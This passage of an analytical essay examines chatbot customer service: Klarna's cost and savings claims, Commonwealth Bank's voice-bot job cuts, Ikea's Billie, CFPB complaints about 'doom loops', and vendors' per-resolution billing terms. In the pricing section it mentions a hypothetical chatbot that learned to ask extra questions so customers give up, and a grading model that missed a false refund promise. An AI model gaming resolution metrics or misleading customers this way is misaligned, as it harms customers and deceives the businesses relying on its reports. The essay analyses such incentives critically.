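Klarna's costs fell by $13 million, or 23%, between the first and third quarters of 2024. A new chatbot that handled two-thirds of chats would produce such a drop, especially if Klarna needed a few months to cut its purchases from suppliers. The yearly total makes the drop harder to see because it includes the launch quarter and an expensive fourth quarter.

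But costs were back up to $51 million by the first quarter of 2025, before Siemiatkowski spoke to Bloomberg, and they stayed between $51 million and $53 million for the rest of the year. The 20% rise in the third quarter looks like the cost of returning to human agents only because costs were unusually low in the same quarter of 2024. Of the $9 million increase, $7 million had already appeared by the first quarter.

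Spending did not jump after the May 2025 announcement. The larger increase came in 2026, when Klarna spent $58 million in the second quarter, 14% more than a year earlier. Purchases grew by 18% over the same period and active customers by 8%, so the cost fell slightly per dollar of purchases and rose by about 5% per customer. Better human support could account for some of the increase, but so could ordinary growth.

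### Why the third quarter of 2025 has two figures

CX Dive (2025) reported in November that Klarna's customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million, whereas Klarna's release gives $53 million and $44 million.

The most likely explanation is that Klarna publishes two versions of its costs and CX Dive used the adjusted one for the third quarter. The adjusted version leaves out depreciation, share-based pay and severance. In the fourth quarter of 2024, for example, Klarna reported $54 million for customer service and operations, or $46 million after taking out $5 million for restructuring and $3 million for share-based pay.

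The sale of Klarna Checkout and changes in exchange rates fit less well as explanations. Klarna's release gives third-quarter figures with and without Klarna Checkout, and service costs are the same in both. Exchange rates could explain the gap between $53 million and $50 million, but Klarna's currency adjustment changes only the current year's figures, so it would not turn the previous year's $44 million into $42 million.

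In the third quarter, both the reported and the adjusted cost rose by about a fifth. In the fourth quarter, the reported cost fell from $54 million to $52 million, while the adjusted cost rose 10%, from $46 million to $51 million. Depending on which figure they chose, people could cite the fourth quarter as proof that AI was still saving money or that human support was coming back.

Both conclusions would go too far. The reported fall came from one-off costs in 2024. Klarna says the adjusted rise was only 2% after allowing for exchange rates and the sale of Klarna Checkout, in a quarter when purchases grew by 23% on the same basis.

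### The claims of 853 agents and $60 million

At its results presentation in November 2025, Klarna (2025) raised its estimate of the chatbot's work from 700 full-time jobs to 853 and put the saving at $60 million. Siemiatkowski did not explain how Klarna calculated either number, even though the first was precise to a single job.

He also did not say what period the $60 million covered. CX Dive reported that the chatbot "has saved the company $60 million", which suggests a total since the launch. Over about 21 months, that would be roughly $34 million a year, less than the $40 million Klarna had forecast for 2024.

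If the $60 million is a yearly figure, the saving per job has risen from about $57,000 in the 2024 forecast to about $70,000 ($60 million across 853 jobs). Higher supplier prices or a weaker dollar could explain some of the increase.

A yearly saving of $60 million would still be compatible with the accounts. If service costs had grown in line with purchases since 2023, Klarna would have spent about $325 million in 2025 instead of $207 million. The $118 million difference reflects the chatbot and every other improvement combined. Because the comparison is with what Klarna would otherwise have spent, the company can claim a growing saving in a year when its actual costs went up.

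The chatbot's workload has probably grown no faster than Klarna itself. It rose by 22% between February 2024 and November 2025, while Klarna's active customers increased by 28% in 2025 alone. Klarna's 2024 announcement and the spokeswoman in May 2025 both said the chatbot handled two-thirds of enquiries, so its share seems to have reached that level quickly and then stayed there.

Klarna again said that customer satisfaction with the chatbot was "on-par" with that for human agents. It also reported a company-wide net promoter score of 73, which is the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend the company minus the percentage who probably would not. Klarna's score mostly reflects what people think of paying in interest-free instalments, and customers who have never needed help can give the top rating of 10.

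In its release for the fourth quarter of 2025, Klarna (2026) credited AI with much broader savings. It said operating costs had fallen by 8% and headcount by 49% since the end of 2022, while revenue had more than doubled. That period again begins more than a year before the chatbot launched and includes job cuts and a hiring freeze, so the figures cannot show what the chatbot contributed.

Future claims may be harder to follow because Klarna now uses the same name for a different product. Its November 2026 press release, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, announces a "Klarna AI-assistant" that shops, books restaurants and arranges returns over WhatsApp and iMessage. This assistant grew out of the shopping assistant in Klarna's app and is open only to a small group of early users. None of the figures for jobs, savings or satisfaction apply to it.

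### Four explanations for the change

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment" and wondered how much of the saving was for appearances before it went public. Investors paid $1.37 billion for shares in the listing on 10 September 2025. Only about 15% of those shares were new ones sold by Klarna. Existing shareholders sold the rest, though Siemiatkowski kept his, according to Reuters.

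The listing could explain why Klarna publicised its savings so heavily. It explains the May interview less well, because a company that wants a high share price has little reason to volunteer that its service got worse. Mezha reports that the listing was on hold at the time because of volatile markets. Klarna could have wanted to reassure investors who worried about its customers, but an explanation that fits both publicising the savings and admitting to worse service is hard to disprove.

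If Leggett is right that Klarna held back spending on service to look good for the listing, costs should have jumped afterwards. Instead, they fell slightly in the following quarter, and by the middle of 2026 they had risen only about as fast as transactions. Klarna's budgets from before the listing would show whether it held back spending, but they are not public.

A second possibility is that Klarna's managers relied on measures that showed short conversations, steady satisfaction and falling costs, and so did not notice that people with difficult problems were getting worse answers. This would explain why Klarna reported unchanged satisfaction in the same month that its chief executive regretted lower quality. Leggett also said that customers had complained about generic answers and a chatbot that couldn't handle complicated questions, although she did not say how many.

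Siemiatkowski said that cost had counted for too much, but he never said that a measure had misled him. A company can choose a cheaper service knowing that it is worse. To determine whether Klarna did this or was misled by its measures, outsiders would need its satisfaction and repeat-contact rates for each type of request from 2023 onwards, along with evidence of what managers saw at the time.

The simplest reading of Siemiatkowski's words is that Klarna made a decision based on cost and later regretted it. This explanation doesn't depend on a faulty measure, and it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, since cost is much easier to measure than quality. If he was thinking of the outsourced agents, the regret may have been more about cheap suppliers than about the chatbot. But the accounts weaken this explanation, because they show little sign of Klarna paying to undo its mistake. In November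 2025, he told investors that Klarna had no plans to increase its operating spending and did not think hiring was the right approach, apart from a few small exceptions.

The last explanation is that Klarna changed little. It gave simple questions to a chatbot, kept people for the hard ones and then decided to improve its human support. This fits the chatbot's growing workload, the very small pilot and the flat costs of 2025. It doesn't explain why Siemiatkowski described the earlier service as lower in quality, unless he was exaggerating a modest adjustment.

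The third and fourth explanations together are probably closest to the truth. Klarna seems to have regretted how little it had invested in human support, and it responded with a modest change that left the chatbot's role intact. The evidence does not fit the popular story that Klarna replaced its human agents with AI, watched it fail and hired them back. In 2024 Klarna still needed more than 2,000 human agents, and the chatbot did more work after the supposed reversal than before.

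Klarna's growth shows that the cost cutting did not drive customers away en masse, but it could hide a smaller loss. Klarna counts anyone who has bought something, made a payment or logged into its app in the past 12 months as an active customer, so a person who stops using the company after a bad support conversation stays in the total for up to a year. By the time that person drops out of the count, new customers may have made up for the loss.

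Klarna is unusually well placed to measure this loss, *L* in the earlier formula. Siemiatkowski told investors in November 2025 that staff interviewed more than 200 customers and examined 5,000 interactions in detail every week. They then estimated how much each possible improvement would add to Klarna's lifetime profit from its customers. He did not say how many of the 5,000 interactions were with the chatbot. If Klarna applied the same method to customers who left the chatbot without a solution, it could work out how much of the $60 million it really saved.

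## Other companies' results and the contracts that pay per resolution

Klarna's figures were hard to dispute because only Klarna had the records. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia in 2025, phone staff could see whether call volumes were falling, and they disputed the bank's claim that they were.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the bank, Australia's largest, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of these were customer-service roles that the bank planned to replace with a "voice bot", a chatbot that answers the phone. The bank said the voice bot was reducing the calls that reached its staff. Lee, in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, puts the claimed reduction at 2,000 calls a week. A bank spokesman quoted by Cyber Daily said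 that automating simple queries let staff concentrate on complex ones.

Union members said that calls were in fact increasing. The Finance Sector Union said in a notice to members, *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. It also said that the bank refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

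The bank withdrew the 45 job cuts in August. In a statement quoted in techpartner.news' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, it said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologised to the employees and let them choose whether to keep their jobs, move to another job at the bank or leave. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports that the bank also confirmed its decision had been incorrect.

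The two sides' statements agree about the jobs but not about the calls:

| Point | The bank | The union |
|---|---|---|
| The voice bot reduced calls | Yes, by a reported 2,000 a week | No; members called the claim "an outright lie" |
| Calls to staff were rising | Not mentioned in the quoted August statement | Yes, and managers admitted they had not allowed for the rise to last for months |
| The bank still needed the 45 roles | Yes | Yes |
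| Affected staff could stay | Yes | Yes, or take an exit payment |

Lee reports that the bank had to admit that calls had risen. The only other source for this admission is the union's account of what managers told it.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose staff used to take 50,000 calls a week, and demand rose to 55,000, of which the voice bot handled 2,000. The bank could say that the bot kept 2,000 calls a week from reaching staff, even though staff were taking 3,000 more than before. A deflection estimate compares the number of calls staff take with the number they would have taken without the bot, but how many staff a company needs depends on the calls they actually take.

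The claimed reduction also looks too small to explain the job cuts. Cutting 2,000 calls a week removes about 44 calls for each of the 45 people, or about nine per working day. If each person worked 38 hours a week and spent 60% of that time on calls, the average call would have to last about half an hour for 44 calls to fill that time. The bank may have expected the voice bot to take over more calls later, or had other reasons for the cuts.

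None of this shows whether the voice bot gave good answers. Some of the additional calls could have come from people it had failed to help, but neither side claimed that. The dispute ended once the jobs were safe, before anyone had publicly established how the voice bot affected call volume.

### Ikea's chatbot and its retrained staff

Ingka Group, which owns most Ikea stores, took a different approach to the staff whose work it automated. After introducing a chatbot called Billie in 2021, it retrained about 8,500 call-centre employees, who now handle harder queries or sell furniture as interior design advisers. *Inside Ikea's big bet on humans in the age of AI* (Zillman, 2026) reports that Ikea's own customer happiness score has risen from 60% before Billie to 89%. The company's figures are less clear than they look, though nobody seems to have disputed them.

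The best-known figure for Ikea's chatbot Billie, 47%, has been reported with at least two different denominators. The Star's *IKEA bets on remote interior design as AI changes sales strategy* (2023) reported that Billie had handled 47% of customers' queries to call centres over two years. Zillman describes the figure as the share of Billie's users whom it could assist, and says that share is now 74%. If only half of the customers with a question had tried Billie, assisting 47% of them would have meant assisting less than 24% of all customers with a question. Assisting customers also doesn't necessarily mean solving their problems. The rise to 74% may well reflect a better chatbot, but Ikea could also have changed what it counted.

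Ikea's savings estimate seems to treat containment as deflection. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Ikea NLP and AI powered Billie chatbot brings increasing benefits to customers* reports that the 47% amounted to 3.2 million interactions and savings of nearly €13 million, or about €4 each. A short conversation with a human agent costs about that much, so Ingka probably assumed that an agent would otherwise have handled almost every interaction. But Zillman says customers' most common questions included when Ikea opens and whether dogs are allowed in the store. Without the chatbot, many of those people would have looked up the answer or gone to the store without asking.

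The happiness score is measured from an unusually bad period. During the pandemic, Ikea's call centres received up to three times their normal volume and could not keep up. Satisfaction would probably have recovered somewhat even without a chatbot once the queues shortened. Ikea also spent two years training its staff, which should have improved the conversations that Billie did not handle.

The sales figures are harder to reconcile. Zillman reports that the remote-sales centres where the retrained staff work brought in €1.25 billion last fiscal year, after growing by 15% to 20% a year for three years. That growth implies sales of roughly €0.7 billion to €0.8 billion in fiscal year 2022, but in 2023 Ingka reported remote sales of €1.3 billion for fiscal year 2022. Ingka may have used a broader definition of remote sales then, in which case comparing the two figures would not show how well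 the retraining worked.

The Ikea case is still useful because it shows how sales can reduce the net cost of a transfer, *c* in the earlier formula. At Ikea, even staff whose main job is solving problems ask callers whether they want to add something to an order. If a conversation costs $6 and brings in $4 of profit on average, blocking it saves only $2, before counting returning customers and lost loyalty. Such a company has much less reason to hide its human agents, whatever its containment rate.

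CX Today similarly concludes that companies should look at what they do with the time a chatbot frees. It contrasts Ikea with Uber, which cut 10% of its customer-service operations as it adopted AI. A staff cut shows how much labour the company thinks it can do without, but not whether customers are better or worse off.

### What bank customers told a regulator

Customers who can't get help from a company's chatbot sometimes complain to a regulator. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) drew on such complaints and a review of the market for its June 2023 report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*. The report found that the ten largest American commercial banks all used chatbots, and it cited an estimate that 98 million people had used a bank's chatbot in 2022.

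The CFPB concluded that chatbots could help with basic questions but were less effective for more complicated problems. It described "doom loops", in which a customer has a problem the chatbot cannot handle and keeps getting the same useless answers with no way to reach a person. One customer received a collection notice for a debt that was not theirs, and the chatbot kept telling them to log in to an account they did not have. Another customer tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, got stuck in a loop with the virtual assistant and expected a late fee.

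Both conversations would count as contained if the customers eventually closed the window, so complaints can reveal people whose problems don't show up in a company's own log.

The bank in the credit card example can also earn money from bad service, because it collects the late fee. The CFPB did not accuse the bank of planning this, but it said that some companies might choose automation to raise revenue, since software may be less likely than a person to waive a fee. It also noted that people cannot choose their mortgage servicer or credit reporting company. Where they can choose, they usually discover how bad the service is only after signing up. Both conditions make *L*, the future profit lost when a customer is let down, smaller than it would be in a shop.

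Complaints are much better evidence of how chatbots fail than of how often they fail. The report quotes eight, dated between June 2020 and January 2023, and does not say how many others mentioned a chatbot. People who got a quick answer had no reason to complain, and many who gave up would not have bothered. The CFPB said complaints increasingly described problems with chatbots, but that would also happen if more people used chatbots and the failure rate stayed the same. One of the eight complaints is about three successive "chat agents" who failed to open a dispute, and those agents could have been human.

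The agency also said reports had shown savings of $8 billion a year from chatbots, or about $0.70 per conversation. Its source was a forecast made in July 2017.

AP's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* (2023) noted the CFPB's worry that banks would cut staff and give more of their work to AI. The CFPB's own report warned that banks could break existing law if a chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognise a dispute. But the report did not stop banks from replacing staff with AI, and it created no new obligations, according to a footnote. The CFPB promised to keep monitoring the market, and the report was still on its website in July 2026.

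Most of these complaints also predate the spread of chatbots built on large language models, so they are weak evidence of how well current chatbots understand people. But a chatbot that understood language better would still not help the customer without an account unless it could look into the debt or pass the case to someone who could.

### When a seller counts a conversation as resolved

Many companies buy their chatbots from software vendors, and some vendors now charge only for conversations that the chatbot resolves. The contract then has to define a resolution precisely enough to bill for it.

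Intercom charges $0.99 for each "outcome" delivered by Fin, its chatbot. The usual outcome is a resolution, which the customer can confirm by writing something like "that helped". Intercom also bills for an "assumed resolution" if Fin answers and the customer then does nothing for 24 hours. Its terms explicitly include customers who are frustrated with the answer and leave.

A customer's silence does not always count as a resolution. Intercom charges nothing if Fin has only returned a greeting, if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered, or if the customer asks for a person. These rules make the count stricter than a plain containment rate.

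Since May 2026, Zendesk, another vendor, has distinguished between customers who simply stopped writing and those whose requests were resolved. It waits 72 hours after the conversation. If the customer has not followed up, a language model reads the text and judges whether the chatbot satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained resolutions".

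HubSpot, which sells software for marketing, sales and service, has a looser test. It counts a conversation as resolved if its chatbot shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as resetting a password. There must also be no qualifying transfer to a human agent within 72 hours of the customer's last message. A conversation can therefore count as resolved when the customer receives a link to the wrong article and gives up.

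| Seller | Published price | Silence after an answer | What cancels or prevents the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | $0.99 | Counts after 24 hours | The customer asks for more help, or returns to the same conversation later |
| Zendesk | None; set by its sales staff | Counts after 72 hours if a language model judges the request resolved | The customer follows up within 72 hours, or the conversation fails the check |
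| HubSpot | $0.50 | Counts after 72 hours if the chatbot shared a source or did something | A qualifying transfer within 72 hours |

None of the three requires the customer to say the problem is solved. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says Intercom charges only when a customer confirms the resolution, but Intercom's current terms contradict this.

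The definitions affect companies' reports as well as their bills. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) warned buyers that their automated resolution rate might rise because it would now include contained resolutions. Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are verified resolutions and 200 are contained resolutions. The old formula counts only the verified ones, so the rate is 40%. The new formula counts both, so the rate rises to 60% although the chatbot has not changed.

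Zendesk also applied the new definitions to records up to two years old. This keeps the trend on the dashboard consistent, but last year's rate on the dashboard may no longer match the rate in last year's board report. A manager who wants the stricter figure has to look separately at verified resolutions, which are the conversations Zendesk bills for.

The change is odd given Zendesk's own marketing. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* warns buyers about "scaling false success" and says that definitions of resolution vary wildly across the market. However, Zendesk still charges only for verified resolutions.

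### One month's bill

The chatbot in the first worked example took 1,000 conversations. It transferred 250, solved 450 and left 300 customers without a solution. Suppose it runs on Fin, all 250 transferred customers asked for a person, and the 300 split up as follows:

| What happened | Conversations | Billed by Intercom |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asked for a human agent | 250 | 0 |
| Fin solved the problem | 450 | 450 |
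| Fin asked a clarifying question and the customer left | 60 | 0 |
| Fin gave a useless answer; the customer left but later returned to the same conversation | 40 | 0 |
| Fin gave a useless answer; the customer left and either telephoned or gave up | 200 | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **650** |

For companies that use Fin with another supplier's help-desk software, Intercom charges $49 a month, which includes 50 outcomes. The other 600 cost $0.99 each, so the bill is $49 + $594 = $643. (Intercom's own example gives $99.50 for 100 resolutions, but its prices add up to $98.50.)

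Fin would report a resolution rate of 65%, although it solved 45% of the problems. The company would pay about $1.43 for each problem Fin solved, compared with $6 for a human agent, so a contract with a fairly loose definition of resolution can still be a good deal for the buyer.

HubSpot would charge $325 for the same month if its chatbot shared a source in every answer and the 40 returning customers all reached a person within 72 hours. How many conversations Zendesk billed for would depend on its language model. If the model filtered out 150 of the 200 false resolutions and none of the real ones, Zendesk would bill for 500 conversations.

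Now the company makes the transfer option harder to find, as in the earlier example, and another 100 customers give up on reaching a person. If they all leave after a useless answer, Intercom charges the company $99 more. The company avoids 100 conversations with human agents at $6 each, so it appears to be $501 better off. Its reported resolution rate also rises, although 100 people have lost the help they would have received.

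If two-thirds of the blocked customers later telephone and reach a human agent, the company still pays about $400 of the $600. After Intercom's fee, it then saves about $100, or $1 per blocked customer, before subtracting any lost future profit. Intercom keeps its $99 because these customers telephoned instead of returning to the same conversation.

### The case for paying by outcome

Vendors argue that this pricing makes them share the risk of failure. In April 2026, HubSpot switched from charging $1.00 for every conversation to $0.50 for every resolved one. "You pay when it works, full stop," said Jon Dick, its chief customer officer. HubSpot says that its chatbot resolves 65% of conversations. At that rate, buyers used to pay about $1.54 per resolution, as HubSpot defines it.

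The argument has merit. Under the old price, HubSpot earned $3 when a customer needed three conversations to solve one problem, and it earned as much from a chatbot that never solved anything as from a perfect one. A vendor that receives nothing for a failed conversation has a reason to correct wrong answers. The vendor also knows more about its chatbot than the buyer does, so it makes sense for the vendor to carry some of the risk. Forrester, an outside research company, says in *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* that charging for verified resolutions aligns the commercial model with business outcomes.

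But the vendor is paid for whatever the contract counts as a resolution. Intercom earns $0.99 when Fin answers correctly, and also when Fin gives a useless answer and the customer doesn't reply. It earns nothing when the customer asks for a transfer. This incentive resembles that of the hypothetical chatbot that learned to ask one more question because some customers would give up. Intercom's rule about clarifying questions prevents it from earning a fee that way, though it could still earn one if Fin gave another weak answer and the customer gave up. The terms would make such behaviour profitable, but they aren't evidence that Intercom tunes Fin to do it.

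Intercom has reduced its own financial penalty for transferring customers to a person. It used to charge only for resolutions, but it now also charges $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the buyer has designed to end in a transfer. For example, Fin might collect the details of a damaged delivery and then pass the case to the claims team. Intercom earns the same whether such a procedure ends in a resolution or a transfer, so it has no financial reason to keep these customers in the chatbot. Intercom says this broader definition of a billable outcome measures value more accurately and will also work as Fin takes on jobs outside customer service.

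The change gives buyers a small incentive to move transfer instructions out of procedures and into general escalation rules. Intercom bills for a transfer if Fin makes it because of an instruction inside a procedure, but not if Fin makes the same transfer under a general escalation rule. A company with 10,000 such transfers a month could save $9,900 a month by moving the instruction, and its customers wouldn't notice the difference.

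Companies can also pay vendors for outcomes that customers may not want. *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, from another chatbot vendor, Sierra, lists a "saved cancellation" among the results a company can pay for. Everyone benefits if the customer stays because the chatbot fixed a billing mistake, but unless the contract excludes such cases, the vendor also earns its fee when the customer stays because cancelling was too much trouble. The company may profit too, at least until the customer cancels some other way.

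Prices can also depend on the chatbot's own classification of a customer. Intercom's *Fin pricing* lists a charge of $9.99 when Fin classifies a sales prospect as meeting the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when it does not. A buyer would be wise to check how many of the $9.99 prospects go on to buy.

### How well the safeguards work

Requiring customers to confirm that the chatbot solved their problem would stop vendors from charging for silent failures. In the Zendesk forum discussion *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a company with 14 human agents asked Zendesk in May 2024 to count only resolutions that customers confirmed with a click. The company wrote that Zendesk had counted around 1,300 automated resolutions in 30 days, against a monthly allowance of 210. It said that many of these were false and that it expected to pay over $10,000 more a year. This is one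 buyer's complaint, but it shows that a large enough bill can make a company look closely at what counts as resolved.

Billing only for confirmed resolutions would undercount them, because satisfied customers also leave without replying. If one in four of the 450 customers whom Fin helped had confirmed it, Intercom could have billed for about 112 conversations. It would have had to charge roughly $5.70 for each to earn the same $643, which is close to the cost of a human agent handling the conversation. A vendor paid this way would also have a reason to pester customers for confirmation.

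Reversing the charge when a customer returns avoids that problem, but whether this works depends on where and when the customer returns. Intercom cancels the charge even in a later billing period if the customer writes in the same conversation, but it has no obvious way to detect a phone call answered on another system. HubSpot and Zendesk decide after 72 hours, which is too soon to include a customer who waits a week for a promised refund before returning.

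A language model's check, as at Zendesk, can catch a failure visible in the text, such as an answer about the wrong product. It cannot verify that a refund arrived, and it may miss a false promise of one, as the grading model in the Meituan experiment did. The vendor also runs the check that determines its own income. But Zendesk shows the buyer which tier it assigned to each conversation and why, so the buyer can look for mistakes.

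HubSpot's *Analyze your customer agent's performance* describes two measures. The "handle rate" includes conversations that the chatbot later passed to a human agent, while "resolutions" exclude them. By comparing the two, a buyer can see how often the chatbot took part in a conversation without finishing it, but not how many of the silent customers got what they needed.

A buyer could negotiate better protection by combining its own records with the vendor's. It could match billed conversations with telephone calls and emails from the same customers over the next 30 days, and have independent reviewers read a random sample of the rest. If the reviewers found that the chatbot had resolved only 80% of the billed conversations, the vendor would refund 20% of the bill. On a bill of $643, though, the refund would be about $129, which would hardly pay for the reviewers' time. The audit makes financial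 sense mainly for large buyers, or for those who include the value of customers they might otherwise lose.
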